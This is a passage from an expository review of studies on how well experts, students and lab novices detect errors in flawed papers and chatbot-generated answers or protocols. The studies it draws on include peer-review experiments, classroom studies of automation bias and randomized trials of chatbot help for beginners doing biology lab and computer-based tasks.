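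*Who Reviews the Reviewers?* describes a similar test at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* in the same year. Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious drug-trial manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors and received about 200 reviews. The reviewers found about a third of the major errors on average, and 68% did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

The most detailed results come from *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, a 2008 study by Schroter, Black and colleagues. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

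In both studies, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. In the experiment by Baxt and colleagues, they found 39% of the major errors, while reviewers who recommended acceptance found 17%. If the scores were low because reviewers stopped once they found a fatal flaw, those who recommended rejection should have reported fewer errors. Some reviewers surely did stop early, since their job is to advise an editor rather than list every mistake, but many who recommended acceptance had missed what was wrong with the paper.

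The kind of error mattered too. Reviewers in the BMJ study were best at spotting biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't reject it. Most people trained in clinical research know to check the methods section for this flaw. Reviewers did particularly badly with errors about the study's context, which a reader can't detect without knowing what earlier work had found. In a laboratory protocol, the wrong dilution volume is similar to the first kind of error, and the wrong waiting time is similar to the second.

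### The effect of training

The BMJ study also tested training by randomly assigning reviewers to a face-to-face workshop, a package to work through on their own, or neither. *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review*, an earlier report of the trial from 2004, gives the results by group. On the first paper after training, the two trained groups found averages of 3.14 and 2.96 of the nine major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. About six months later, the trained groups no longer had an advantage.

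Finding an extra error per paper is useful, but even the trained reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors. The training was short and taught reviewing to people who already knew their fields, so the study did not test the months of supervised practice that turn a trainee into an expert. Still, given this result, a single workshop on checking AI-generated protocols seems unlikely to have a large or lasting effect. A reminder while people are checking might do more, as the citation checklist did for the NASA scientists.

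### What differs between the tests

| Test | Who took it | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 PhD experts | Explain and fix a described failure | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | Biologists | Choose the fix for a described failure | About 80% on average |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists | Write the fix for a described failure | Median of 42% |
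| Virology Capabilities Test | 36 virology experts | Select every true statement about a laboratory situation | 22.1% on average |
| BMJ, 1998 | 221 reviewers | Review a paper with 8 weaknesses | 25% on average |
| *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, 1998 | About 200 reviewers | Review a paper with 10 major errors | About a third on average |
| BMJ, 2008 report | 607 reviewers | Review three papers with 9 major errors each | 29% to 33% on average |

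These percentages aren't a sound basis for ranking the groups, because a point in the virology test requires several correct judgments in a row, while a BMJ reviewer earned a point for any comment that identified an error. All the participants were also qualified, so the table can't show how much better they did than students would have.

People who take a troubleshooting test know that something is wrong, whereas a scientist with a chatbot's protocol doesn't and may not be looking for errors at all. The journal experiments offer only a weak test of whether a warning would help. Godlee and colleagues left one group of reviewers unaware that they were in a study, and it did no better or worse than the others. But reviewers can know that a paper is part of a study without knowing that someone has planted eight weaknesses in it. An explicit warning could still help, particularly with errors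 that a reader would recognize at once but has no reason to look for.

Time limits probably don't explain the low scores in the journal experiments, because the reviewers worked on their own schedule and could look things up. However, they had other work to do and weren't required to spend a whole day on the paper. *What Makes a Good Reviewer and a Good Review for a General Medical Journal?*, a study of real BMJ reviews by Black, van Rooyen and colleagues, also from 1998, found that quality rose with the time spent on a review up to about three hours, but not beyond. The study measured quality by editors' and authors' ratings rather than errors found, but it suggests that experts will check a protocol poorly if they hurry and will gain little from a second afternoon on it. OpenAI reports neither a time limit nor what the experts could consult in the two troubleshooting tests it ran itself,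 which makes their scores harder to interpret.

The effect of specialty is even less clear, because none of these experiments gave the same faulty text to specialists and to scientists from a neighboring field. Every BMJ reviewer received the same papers, so many must have been reading outside their own subject. Most of the planted errors concerned general research methods, which may be why these reviewers could find any of them. The virologists answered questions from their own areas and averaged only 22.1%, but their answers were scored much more harshly.

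The participants also couldn't run anything. A scientist can tell from a failed run that there is a fault, but the TroubleshootingBench scores suggest that even experts often can't identify it from a written description. At the bench, a scientist puzzled by the pale color in the enzyme assay could repeat the assay, read the sample every five minutes, and see the color fading within half an hour. Written tests therefore underestimate what experts can work out after a failure. Being able to run the protocol doesn't help with errors that someone has to catch before the first run, such as the missing instruction to add acid to water.

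## Students judging chatbot answers in teaching laboratories

Observations of laboratory classes show that students often accept wrong answers from chatbots, as do exercises in which students judged answers but had no procedure to carry out. It is less clear why they accept them. No controlled study appears to have tested automation bias in pre-lab work in chemistry, biology or physics, for instance by giving students a protocol with planted errors and telling only half of them that a chatbot wrote it.

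### Three reasons for missing an error

A student who measures out the 8.3 mL of acid a chatbot specified may not know how to calculate the right volume, may know how but not check, or may doubt the answer but defer to the chatbot.

A count of missed errors can't distinguish between these three explanations, because the flask ends up with the same wrong volume in all three cases. A researcher would also have to find out what the student could do without the chatbot, and what the student did and thought before accepting its answer.

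| Explanation | What a researcher would need to see | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Lacking the knowledge | The student can't solve the problem alone either | Teaching the subject, or a more experienced checker |
| Not checking | The student can solve it alone but doesn't test the chatbot's answer | A required calculation or a checklist |
| Deferring despite doubt | The student reaches a different answer or voices a doubt, then follows the chatbot | Someone to ask, and encouragement to disagree |

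The clearest example of automation bias is a student who doubts the chatbot's answer but defers to it anyway. Not checking also counts if the student had the knowledge to find the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias discourages people from reasoning and verifying for themselves, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. In aviation and in monitoring tasks, it has led people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that an automated system failed to flag. Students can make both mistakes with a chatbot's protocol, by using the wrong volume and by not noticing that the instruction to add acid to water is missing.

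### Chatbots in chemistry and physics labs

Ruff, Franz and West came closest to studying protocols, in a 2024 paper in the *Journal of Chemical Education*. According to the literature review in *Generative AI as a lab partner* (Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger, 2024), university students with little or no experience of such tools used ChatGPT to develop methods for laboratory proposals in analytical and inorganic chemistry. ChatGPT mixed correct advice about specific procedures with vague or wrong advice, which made it hard to get useful information. Students with more theoretical and experimental knowledge used it more effectively.

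Those students may have rejected more of the bad advice, or they may have asked better questions and received less of it. Only the first would show that they were better at catching errors. The model was GPT-3.5, which is several generations old, so the amount of bad advice it gave is out of date. The gap between students may well have persisted, since someone still has to recognize newer models' mistakes.

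In *Students' Use of ChatGPT as a Source of Information* (2026), Kadayıfçı and colleagues studied university students in a chemistry lab. The students were using Tollens and Fehling reagents to test aldehydes and ketones, two related families of compounds. An aldehyde leaves a silver mirror on the glass with Tollens reagent and a red solid with Fehling's, while most ketones produce neither. The students used ChatGPT to revise their answers on an activity sheet, and the researchers analyzed the students' questions, ChatGPT's replies and the changes to the sheets.

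Most of ChatGPT's replies were correct, and they were particularly useful for preparing the reagents, designing the experiment and collecting data. But the students did not evaluate them critically, so they accepted some incomplete or wrong information as correct. The long, complex answers also made it hard to pick out what was important, especially when students were explaining their results.

Accepting every chatbot reply can be a reasonable way to fill in a worksheet if most replies are right, but it is a poor way to prepare a reagent. Tollens reagent can form explosive silver compounds if left standing, so chemists make it fresh and destroy any leftovers. A student who accepted a recipe without that warning might not have known about the hazard, or might have known but not thought about it, and the acceptance alone doesn't show which.

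Kilde-Westberg and colleagues recorded more of what students were thinking. In March 2024 they filmed 19 Swedish high-school students, in seven groups, measuring the speed of sound with an acoustic levitator. Two facing speakers create a standing wave that holds a small polystyrene bead in mid-air. As the speakers move closer together, the bead jumps up at regular intervals, and their spacing gives the wavelength. Multiplying the wavelength by the frequency of 40,000 Hz gives the speed of sound. At 344 m/s, the wavelength would be 8.6 mm.

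The researchers left the equations out of the manual so that students would need to consult ChatGPT, which again ran GPT-3.5. A researcher was in the room but answered no physics questions. Each group sent ChatGPT between 2 and 17 prompts, mostly after collecting its data.

One group couldn't work out what to do with its measurements, so it asked ChatGPT for the speed of sound at 22 °C and used the answer, 344 m/s, as its result. One student called this "a good average of previous research results." The number was right, and a teacher who looked only at the final answer would have seen nothing wrong. But because the group had not used its own data, it couldn't tell whether its measurements were any good.

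A group in the most advanced physics course caught an error. ChatGPT gave the group two formulas for the speed of sound, which produced about 2,000 m/s and about 344 m/s. The students preferred the second because its result was more reasonable. The first formula had the right form but gave the gas constant in the wrong units. One student guessed this, though partly because he thought nobody would put false physics into the training data. The students needed only a rough idea of the answer to notice the problem, as would be the case with the acid volume.

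Another group compared ChatGPT's answers with their own results and still reached a wrong explanation. These students were in the first physics course, which doesn't cover sound. They collected and analyzed their data without trouble, then asked ChatGPT several questions about why the bead floats. At first they had the promising idea that the waves from the two speakers sometimes strengthen each other. ChatGPT's explanations introduced concepts they didn't know, and they ended up believing that air particles pushed the bead up from below. Because they had checked the replies, the main problem was that they didn't know enough to judge them. They may also have deferred to ChatGPT a little, since they gave up a better idea of their own.

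In most other exchanges, the groups treated ChatGPT's answers as true. Yet after the lab, all but one remained skeptical of its calculations. They trusted its answers about theory much more, and most saw no need to check them. Students with that attitude might well recalculate the acid volume in a protocol but accept the missing safety instruction and the 30-minute wait.

The recordings and chat logs make this one of the few studies that can distinguish between the three explanations in individual cases, but seven groups are too few to show which is most common. The students were also younger than undergraduates, and a stronger model would not have made all the same mistakes.

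### How far knowledge helps

*How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein, 2023) tested whether students who know a topic are better at recognizing wrong answers about it. In early 2023, the researchers gave 102 first- and second-year physics students at the University of Göttingen three questions with four answers each. For each question, ChatGPT had written three answers, all of them wrong, incomplete or misleading, and the researchers had written a correct one, which they also attributed to ChatGPT. Before seeing the answers, the students estimated how many of six exam points they would get for the question. They then rated each answer's accuracy and language out of five.

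The first question was about rolling motion, and most of the students had seen it in an exercise a few weeks earlier. They rated the correct answer 4.03 for accuracy, and the reported averages imply a rating of about 2.1 for the three faulty answers. Their ratings for language differed much less, at 4.1 for the correct answer and about 3.6 for the faulty ones. These students could evidently recognize that a well-written answer was wrong when they had studied the topic.

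The students did worse on a question about fluids that was new to most of them: why do scraps of paper at the bottom of a glass of water gather in the middle when the water is stirred? Friction slows the water's rotation near the bottom, which sets up a second flow that carries the scraps inward. One of ChatGPT's answers instead attributed this to a "buoyancy effect" and a natural balancing of currents. Students rated its accuracy almost as high as the correct answer's. According to the paper's abstract, the two ratings were equally good, but the detailed analysis showed a statistically significant difference in favor of the correct answer.

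Students who expected better exam marks rated correct answers further above faulty ones on the first question. The same relationship appeared, less clearly, on the second question, which was about waves. Expected marks accounted for 14% of the variation in the rating gap on the first question and 11% on the second. The fluids question showed no such relationship, perhaps because hardly any students knew enough to tell the answers apart. Physics faculty who rated the answers in a pilot distinguished between them more sharply than the students did.

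Students who thought an answer was well written also tended to think it was accurate, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.60. Fluent wording may have made answers more convincing, or believing an answer may have made it seem clearer.

The study is good evidence that knowing a topic helps students judge chatbot answers, with a few reservations. The students estimated their own knowledge and weren't tested on it. They also saw a correct answer alongside the faulty ones, which chatbot users usually don't. The first-semester students spent an average of only 14 minutes on the whole survey. The answers came from a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they don't show how good current chatbots' answers are.

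*VArsity* (2025) reports that 30 students in a spring 2025 power-engineering course analyzed a solution by OpenAI's o1 model to a problem about power factor correction. Power factor correction means adjusting a circuit so that it draws less current for the same useful power. The solution had three errors. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none.

The 30 students made 50 of a possible 90 catches across the three errors, a hit rate of 56%. If every student had a 56% chance of catching each error independently, about five would have found all three and about three would have found none. Instead, 11 found all three and seven found none, so students who caught one error were more likely to catch the others. An instructor would do better to find out which students catch nothing than to assume that everyone catches about half.

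Since the students were looking for errors as part of a graded assignment, inattention is less likely than usual to explain the errors they missed, although some may have made little effort. One student solved the problem before looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer and didn't know how to proceed. Teachers often recommend solving a problem independently before consulting a chatbot, but this only exposes errors that the student doesn't also make.

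Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, also had students try a problem before asking whether they would accept a chatbot's solution. The 20 students were training to be physics teachers in Uruguay, and the problem was to find the electric field near a charged rod. Eight solved it at least partly, and 12 did not reach a consistent result. Each student then gave the problem to a chatbot, usually GPT-5.4 mini, and read the reply once. All 20 replies were correct.

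No student accepted the solution straight away. Sixteen leaned toward accepting it but wanted to check one or two points, and four held off accepting it, two from each group. The students differed more in their reasons than in their decisions. Those who had solved the problem at least partly looked at signs, units, assumptions and the logic of the method. The others mostly couldn't follow the integration. One wrote that the solution skipped steps "that seem important to me."

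The two groups' decisions looked equally good, but many students in the second group couldn't have carried out the checks they asked for. Asking students to attempt the problem first revealed this difference, and more studies could easily add this step. But because every solution was correct, the results can't show whether either group would have caught an error. The exercise also encouraged caution, because students had just spent about 15 minutes listing what makes a solution valid and could ask for further checks without having to do them.

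### Students who don't check

The clearest controlled evidence comes from online learning in science and technology subjects. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how well learners handled a teaching chatbot's factual errors. According to Stevens News, learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though they had an incentive to report errors and tools to double-check the answers. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, compared with 60–66% for learners whose chatbot made none.

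A hit rate of 15% is far below the 56% in the power-engineering course. Students in that course had a set assignment about the errors, while these learners had to watch for errors while trying to learn something new. They knew little about the topic, but they could look things up, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they missed so much. Some may have had doubts that they didn't report.

In a later paper, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers blamed missed errors on excessive trust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains. Overload and the wish to finish quickly both discourage a student doing the pre-lab the night before a session from checking, and there is usually no reward for finding an error. But the student will have to carry out the procedure the next day, which may be a stronger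 incentive to check than a bonus in an online study. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Even students who have just practiced the relevant physics may not use it when they judge a chatbot's answer. Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026), in *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, worked with 24 groups of three students in an introductory physics lab. Fifteen groups first solved a problem about a ball rolling down a slope, and most derived the right equation. All 24 then evaluated a solution that o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave to a harder problem about a small ball rolling inside a spinning bowl.

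The problem asked for a plot of the ball's height, but the model skipped the numerical calculation needed for the plot and only described its general shape. Many of the 15 groups still gave the solution high marks because it looked polished and organized, and there was no clear sign that they had checked the physics or compared the result with the question. Noticing the missing calculation takes less physics than solving the problem, so it is plausible that many of these groups missed it because they didn't check.

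Several other groups criticized the solution because of their own misconceptions. In a laboratory, such a group might mistake a sound step for an error and change it. Encouraging students to distrust chatbots could therefore lead them to flag more sound steps as well as more errors.

The remaining nine groups had spent the preparation time criticizing an AI-written solution to the slope problem, using 15 questions. They more often identified the flaws that experts had found, including the missing calculation. The study is small and exploratory. The researchers compared whole lab sections and described patterns instead of counting errors, so the benefit is uncertain. The study fits with efforts to teach checking as part of the lab, such as the cobalt chloride experiment in *Exploring generative AI application in general chemistry*.

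Students also need a checking method that can expose the error. The levitation group that caught the bad formula sometimes double-checked ChatGPT by asking again in a new chat. This can work if the model's errors vary between attempts. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, found that the errors often don't vary. Around the end of 2025, the researchers gave three models 21 new questions about relative motion, 30 times each. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, and GPT-5.2, with reasoning mode off, averaged 73%. A sample of 267 first-year students had averaged 62%.

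On one question about adding velocities, GPT-5.2 was wrong all 30 times and kept choosing the same wrong option. About 84% of the students had answered it correctly. Asking the model again would only have made a student more confident in the wrong answer, but most students could have found the error by solving the problem themselves. Most of the models' failures came from misreading the drawings. Newer models have replaced these three and probably make fewer such errors, but their remaining errors may be just as consistent.

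### Trust and deference

Deference is harder to observe than ignorance or a lack of checking, because a student can have a doubt without telling anyone. In a 2023 study that Kilde-Westberg and colleagues summarize, Ding and colleagues had students use ChatGPT as a tutor. Students' preconceptions about what such tools can do affected how much they trusted its answers, and many trusted them blindly. The finding dates from ChatGPT's first year, when few students had learned anything about how chatbots work. It is also better evidence of a lack of checking than of deference, since a student who trusts blindly has no doubts to set aside.

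Graduate students can also be too confident in a chatbot's answers. In *Large Language Models for Education*, Perez, Shimogawa and colleagues (2025) describe ChemTAsk, a question-answering system they built using GPT-4-turbo and course materials. In spring 2024, students in an advanced biological chemistry course at the University of Pennsylvania could email it questions about assignments or class material. Of the 17 students who completed a survey at the end, 14 had used the system. They generally thought its answers were correct.

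Reviewers with a background in the subject later graded answers to 50 representative questions without knowing whether ChemTAsk or human teaching assistants had written them. They found errors in ChemTAsk's answers but rated it 4.7 out of 5 for overall correctness, slightly above the 4.5 they gave the teaching assistants, so the students' general impression was mostly right. The survey asked about answers in general, so it can't show that any student accepted a particular wrong one, although Perez and colleagues reasonably infer that some did. The researcher who monitored the exchanges during the course had noticed no obvious factual errors. This was a lecture course and the model is now old, so the study is at best indirect evidence about laboratories.

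*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) looked at individual answers instead. In autumn 2023, 182 students at Johns Hopkins University used GPT-4 during short quizzes in subjects including chemistry and physics. The researchers classified each of 315 conversations by whether the chatbot was right, whether its reply was relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was correct.

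Students followed 30 of GPT-4's 56 wrong replies (54%) and 131 of its 212 correct, relevant ones (62%), so they were only slightly better at choosing which replies to follow than if they had ignored the content. The researchers concluded that the students did not over-rely on AI, partly because students more often failed after ignoring correct advice (46 cases) than after following wrong advice (13 cases). Those raw counts are misleading because GPT-4 gave almost four times as many correct, relevant replies as wrong ones.

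Even that comparison is shaky. Seventeen of the 30 students who followed a wrong reply still got the right answer, a slightly higher share than among those who followed correct and relevant advice. Some of the "wrong" replies may have been harmless. In one, GPT-4 gave both −617.00 and −618.67 as the answer to the same sum, and a student could have used the second, which is right. Another model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human ones in just over 85% of test cases, so a few of the 56 may not have been wrong. The study also has no record of what students would have answered on their own, so it can't separate the three explanations.

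Students completed a survey after the programming experiment by Pitts and colleagues. Those who said they were more inclined to accept suggestions without understanding or verifying them had followed more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.36). Some students apparently knew they were accepting too much, but the sample was small, and the correlation can't show how many of them had a specific doubt.

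Students who followed more wrong suggestions also trusted the assistant more afterward (0.44). Pitts and colleagues suggest that trust and over-reliance may increase each other. A simpler explanation is that students who don't notice errors have no reason to lose trust. General trust in AI before the task did not predict over-reliance, which fits the simpler explanation a little better.

A direct test of deference would record students' own answers before they saw the chatbot's. The question about adding velocities would suit this test because most students get it right and GPT-5.2 got it wrong every time. Students who changed a correct answer to match the chatbot's would have deferred to it, though some might have guessed their first answer, so the researchers would also have to ask how confident they were in it. An instructor could do much the same in a pre-lab by having students calculate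 the volume of acid before they see the protocol.

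## Beginners using chatbots at the bench

A wrong answer that a student might never notice on a worksheet can later show up at the bench as dead cells or an empty tube. Bench trials therefore give beginners a goal, let some of them use chatbots, and compare whose experiments work. In the largest trial so far, beginners with chatbots got further than those without, but they were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. Their notebooks suggest that many of them started with a faulty plan, so lack of practical skill was only part of the problem.

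### What success and failure can show

An experiment needs both a workable plan and good enough execution, so the success rate among beginners is the share who start with a workable plan multiplied by the share of those who carry it out successfully. A success rate of 20% could mean that 25% had a workable plan and 80% of those succeeded, or that 80% had a workable plan and 25% of those succeeded. The first case calls for better checking of plans and the second for more pipetting practice, but researchers can't distinguish the two if they record only final results.

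Even p does not measure how well beginners catch errors. A beginner may have a workable plan because the chatbot made no mistakes, because they corrected one, or because they ignored the chatbot and copied a procedure from a website. Failure can also be hard to recognize. In the enzyme assay described earlier, a student who waits the full 30 minutes still gets a color reading and might report it as a weak but real result.

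### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. To study the risk of misuse, the researchers tested whether chatbots could help untrained people do the kind of work needed to make a virus. They used low-risk materials and split the work into five tasks: measuring small volumes, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three tasks made up the core sequence.

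The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Undergraduates made up 81% of the group, and about half the participants came from biological subjects, so most had some background in science but were new to lab work. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025.

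The beginners were not given a protocol, so they had to find or write their own, work out what equipment they needed, and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked but could not ask another person for help. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Participants were in a similar position to someone who gets a protocol from a chatbot and has nobody to check it, except that they decided for themselves how much to use the chatbots. Everyone had also completed four hours of training in using language models, which covered how to deal with made-up information, so the chatbot group had some warning that answers could be wrong.

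### How far the beginners got

Active Site gives these success rates in its summary of the trial:

| Task | With chatbots | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). Different results for one or two people could have reversed the order. The confidence interval for the effect of chatbots ranges from a drop of about three quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling, so the trial can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

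The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, and forecasters had expected them too. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results came out. Hong and colleagues report forecast success rates of 27% with chatbots and 12% without. Specialists evidently find it hard to judge what a beginner will struggle with, and they could make the same mistake when deciding which parts of a protocol a student can safely check alone.

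The clearest benefit was in cell culture, the work of keeping cells alive, where 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others. The P value was 0.059, meaning a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if chatbots made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was slightly wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Both comparisons used one-sided tests, which make it easier to reach significance. Chatbot users also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

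Chatbot users also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the other group completed the step. (Active Site's summary gives 16 out of 17.) This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. A statistical model that accounted for this estimated an 81% to 96% probability of some benefit, depending on the task.

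### Wrong plans at the bench

The two groups' results for DNA assembly are the most informative about errors. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them. This required a computer and knowledge of what to look for, but no manual skill. In the transcripts, the chatbots often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong reagents. Chatbot users made their first request for materials sooner than the other group, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

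Even that measure overstated how well the chatbot group did. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Of the 77 chatbot users, 60 had requested materials for the task, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had ordered several pieces of DNA, and only some of the pieces were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

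The original count implied that 93% of these participants had a workable plan and only 21% of those could carry it out. The corrected figures are 48% and 41%. The overall success rate is about 20% either way, but with the corrected figures, bad plans account for about as much of the failure as poor execution does. Some of the people with bad plans would presumably have failed at the bench anyway.

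These errors had also persisted despite a good deal of feedback. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt before giving up or running out of time, by which point many had presumably seen earlier attempts fail. Participants could also send their DNA away for sequencing and get results within a day. But a beginner can't tell from a failed attempt whether the plan was wrong or the pipetting was careless, and someone who suspects their own technique will repeat the same bad plan more carefully.

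The count of chatbot users who went wrong, 31 of 60, doesn't show what share of the chatbots' errors beginners caught. Some of the 31 may have misread good advice or found the wrong answer on a website, and some of the other 29 may have received bad advice and rejected it. Calculating the share caught would require pairing each wrong recommendation with what the participant did next. The counts also don't show whether people with the internet alone chose any better, because they cover only the chatbot users.

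### Whether the beginners noticed

Between the second and eighth weeks, chatbot users' belief that the chatbots were helping them fell, while people in the other group became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort, so Hong and colleagues think the drop reflected the chatbots' limitations and not simply the difficulty of the work.

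That seems right, and it fits with the earlier suggestion that students who never notice an error have no reason to lose trust. Failed experiments gave these participants a reason. However, a person can decide after six weeks that chatbots are unreliable and still not know which step in a protocol is faulty.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong or incomplete answer, or to ask a good follow-up question, whereas experts can use the good suggestions and discard the bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. The trial included no experts, and the researchers did not ask participants to judge whether particular answers were correct. The low success rate could also have occurred because participants didn't check for errors they were able to recognize.

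The researchers also suggest that participants may not have used the chatbots as well as they could have. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, for example to ask whether their cells looked healthy. But people who used the chatbots more did no better at cell culture. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the chatbots more, which gave bad advice and responded poorly to badly written questions.

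Participants who ordered several pieces of DNA may have doubted the chatbot's choice, since anyone who trusted it completely would have had little reason to ask for alternatives. But they may also have been following advice to try several, or ordering extras to save time, so it's impossible to tell from the orders how many deferred to the chatbot despite their doubts.

In the trial, participants with more biology experience were no more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.02 for each standard deviation of experience, where 1 means no relationship). Those who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed (odds ratio 1.91). The average participant scored about 5 out of 30 for experience, so the trial compared beginners with slightly more experienced ones and can't rule out that greater experience helps. Cell culture was also the task for which the chatbots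 gave usable step-by-step instructions, which left fewer errors for an experienced person to catch.

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Hong and colleagues think demonstrations may be better than text for teaching things such as what healthy cells look like. A video can also be an independent check, since a beginner who watches someone do the procedure may notice a step that the chatbot left out. Nobody recorded whether participants used videos this way.

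### Smaller bench trials

Other published bench trials are too small to add much. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. The participants had to get bacteria to take up a supplied piece of DNA and make a particular peptide (a short chain of amino acids), then confirm that it had worked. Some could use an AI reasoning model, while the control group had only the internet. Los Alamos employs many scientists, so some novices may well have had doctorates in other fields.

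The pilot seems to have had five people in each group. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2025 laboratory pilot of that size, in which the AI group tended to do better but there were too few people to establish a difference. Suppose four of five people had succeeded with AI and one of five without. If AI made no difference and five of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would still give the AI group a lead at least that large about 10% of the time. The same paper lists an eight-person laboratory trial by Anthropic that found no evidence of a benefit.

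The Los Alamos pilot is still a useful model for a better study. Its participants were adults used to technical work but not to biology, much like the physics professor checking an enzyme assay. A larger version could save each participant's AI-generated protocol, record every change they made to it, and compare their corrections with those of biologists given the same protocols.

### When the whole task is on a computer

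Beginners appear to gain much more from chatbots on computer-based biology tasks than on physical lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten novices, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered shorter questions and alternated between having chatbots and only the internet. The other 47 could program and did longer tasks, mostly one each, with or without chatbots.

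Chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as making novices 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with chatbots. Novices using chatbots were still wrong about five times out of six, though several of the tests gave no credit for partly correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the tests, and novices with chatbots beat the experts on three. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 27.7% and the experts 22.2%. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices 25.3%. The conditions favored the novices, who could spend an hour and a half on questions like these, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes each and no chatbot. The results show that a novice with a chatbot can produce good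 answers, but not that the novice can tell which ones are good.

Models working alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice as much as the novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, the models scored 60.5% alone, and the novices using them scored 42.2%. The novices would have done better by copying the best model's answers.

A little algebra shows what this could imply about checking. Suppose a model gets a share m of the questions right. The person using it wrongly changes a share f of the right answers and successfully corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The person's final accuracy is then:

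A = m(1 − f) + (1 − m)c

On the molecular biology test, m is 0.492 and A is 0.253. To get that score, the novices must have changed about 49% of the right answers to wrong ones, or more if they corrected any wrong answers.

The calculation assumes that the novices received the same answers the models gave alone, but they probably didn't. The novices could choose from several models, including weaker ones, and the figure for models alone appears to be for the best performer. They may also have left out important details when they rewrote a question. Zhang and colleagues think that users failed to draw out the models' best answers, which would make them poor at asking questions rather than at checking answers. The scores can't show which of these was the problem, but they do rule out that these novices improved the answers much by checking them on most of the tests.

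The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with chatbots scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. Some of that lead may not be real, because a few participants found the questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

### Trying to verify, and being too sure

Zhang and colleagues report that 83.1% of the novices with chatbots tried to verify the output at some point, and 51.9% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Only 16.9% ever described correcting a major error, and some of those errors may have been their own. These percentages are approximate because another language model assigned the labels from participants' notes. Still, far more novices tried to check the output than described correcting a major error, which suggests that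 unwillingness to check was not the main obstacle to catching errors.

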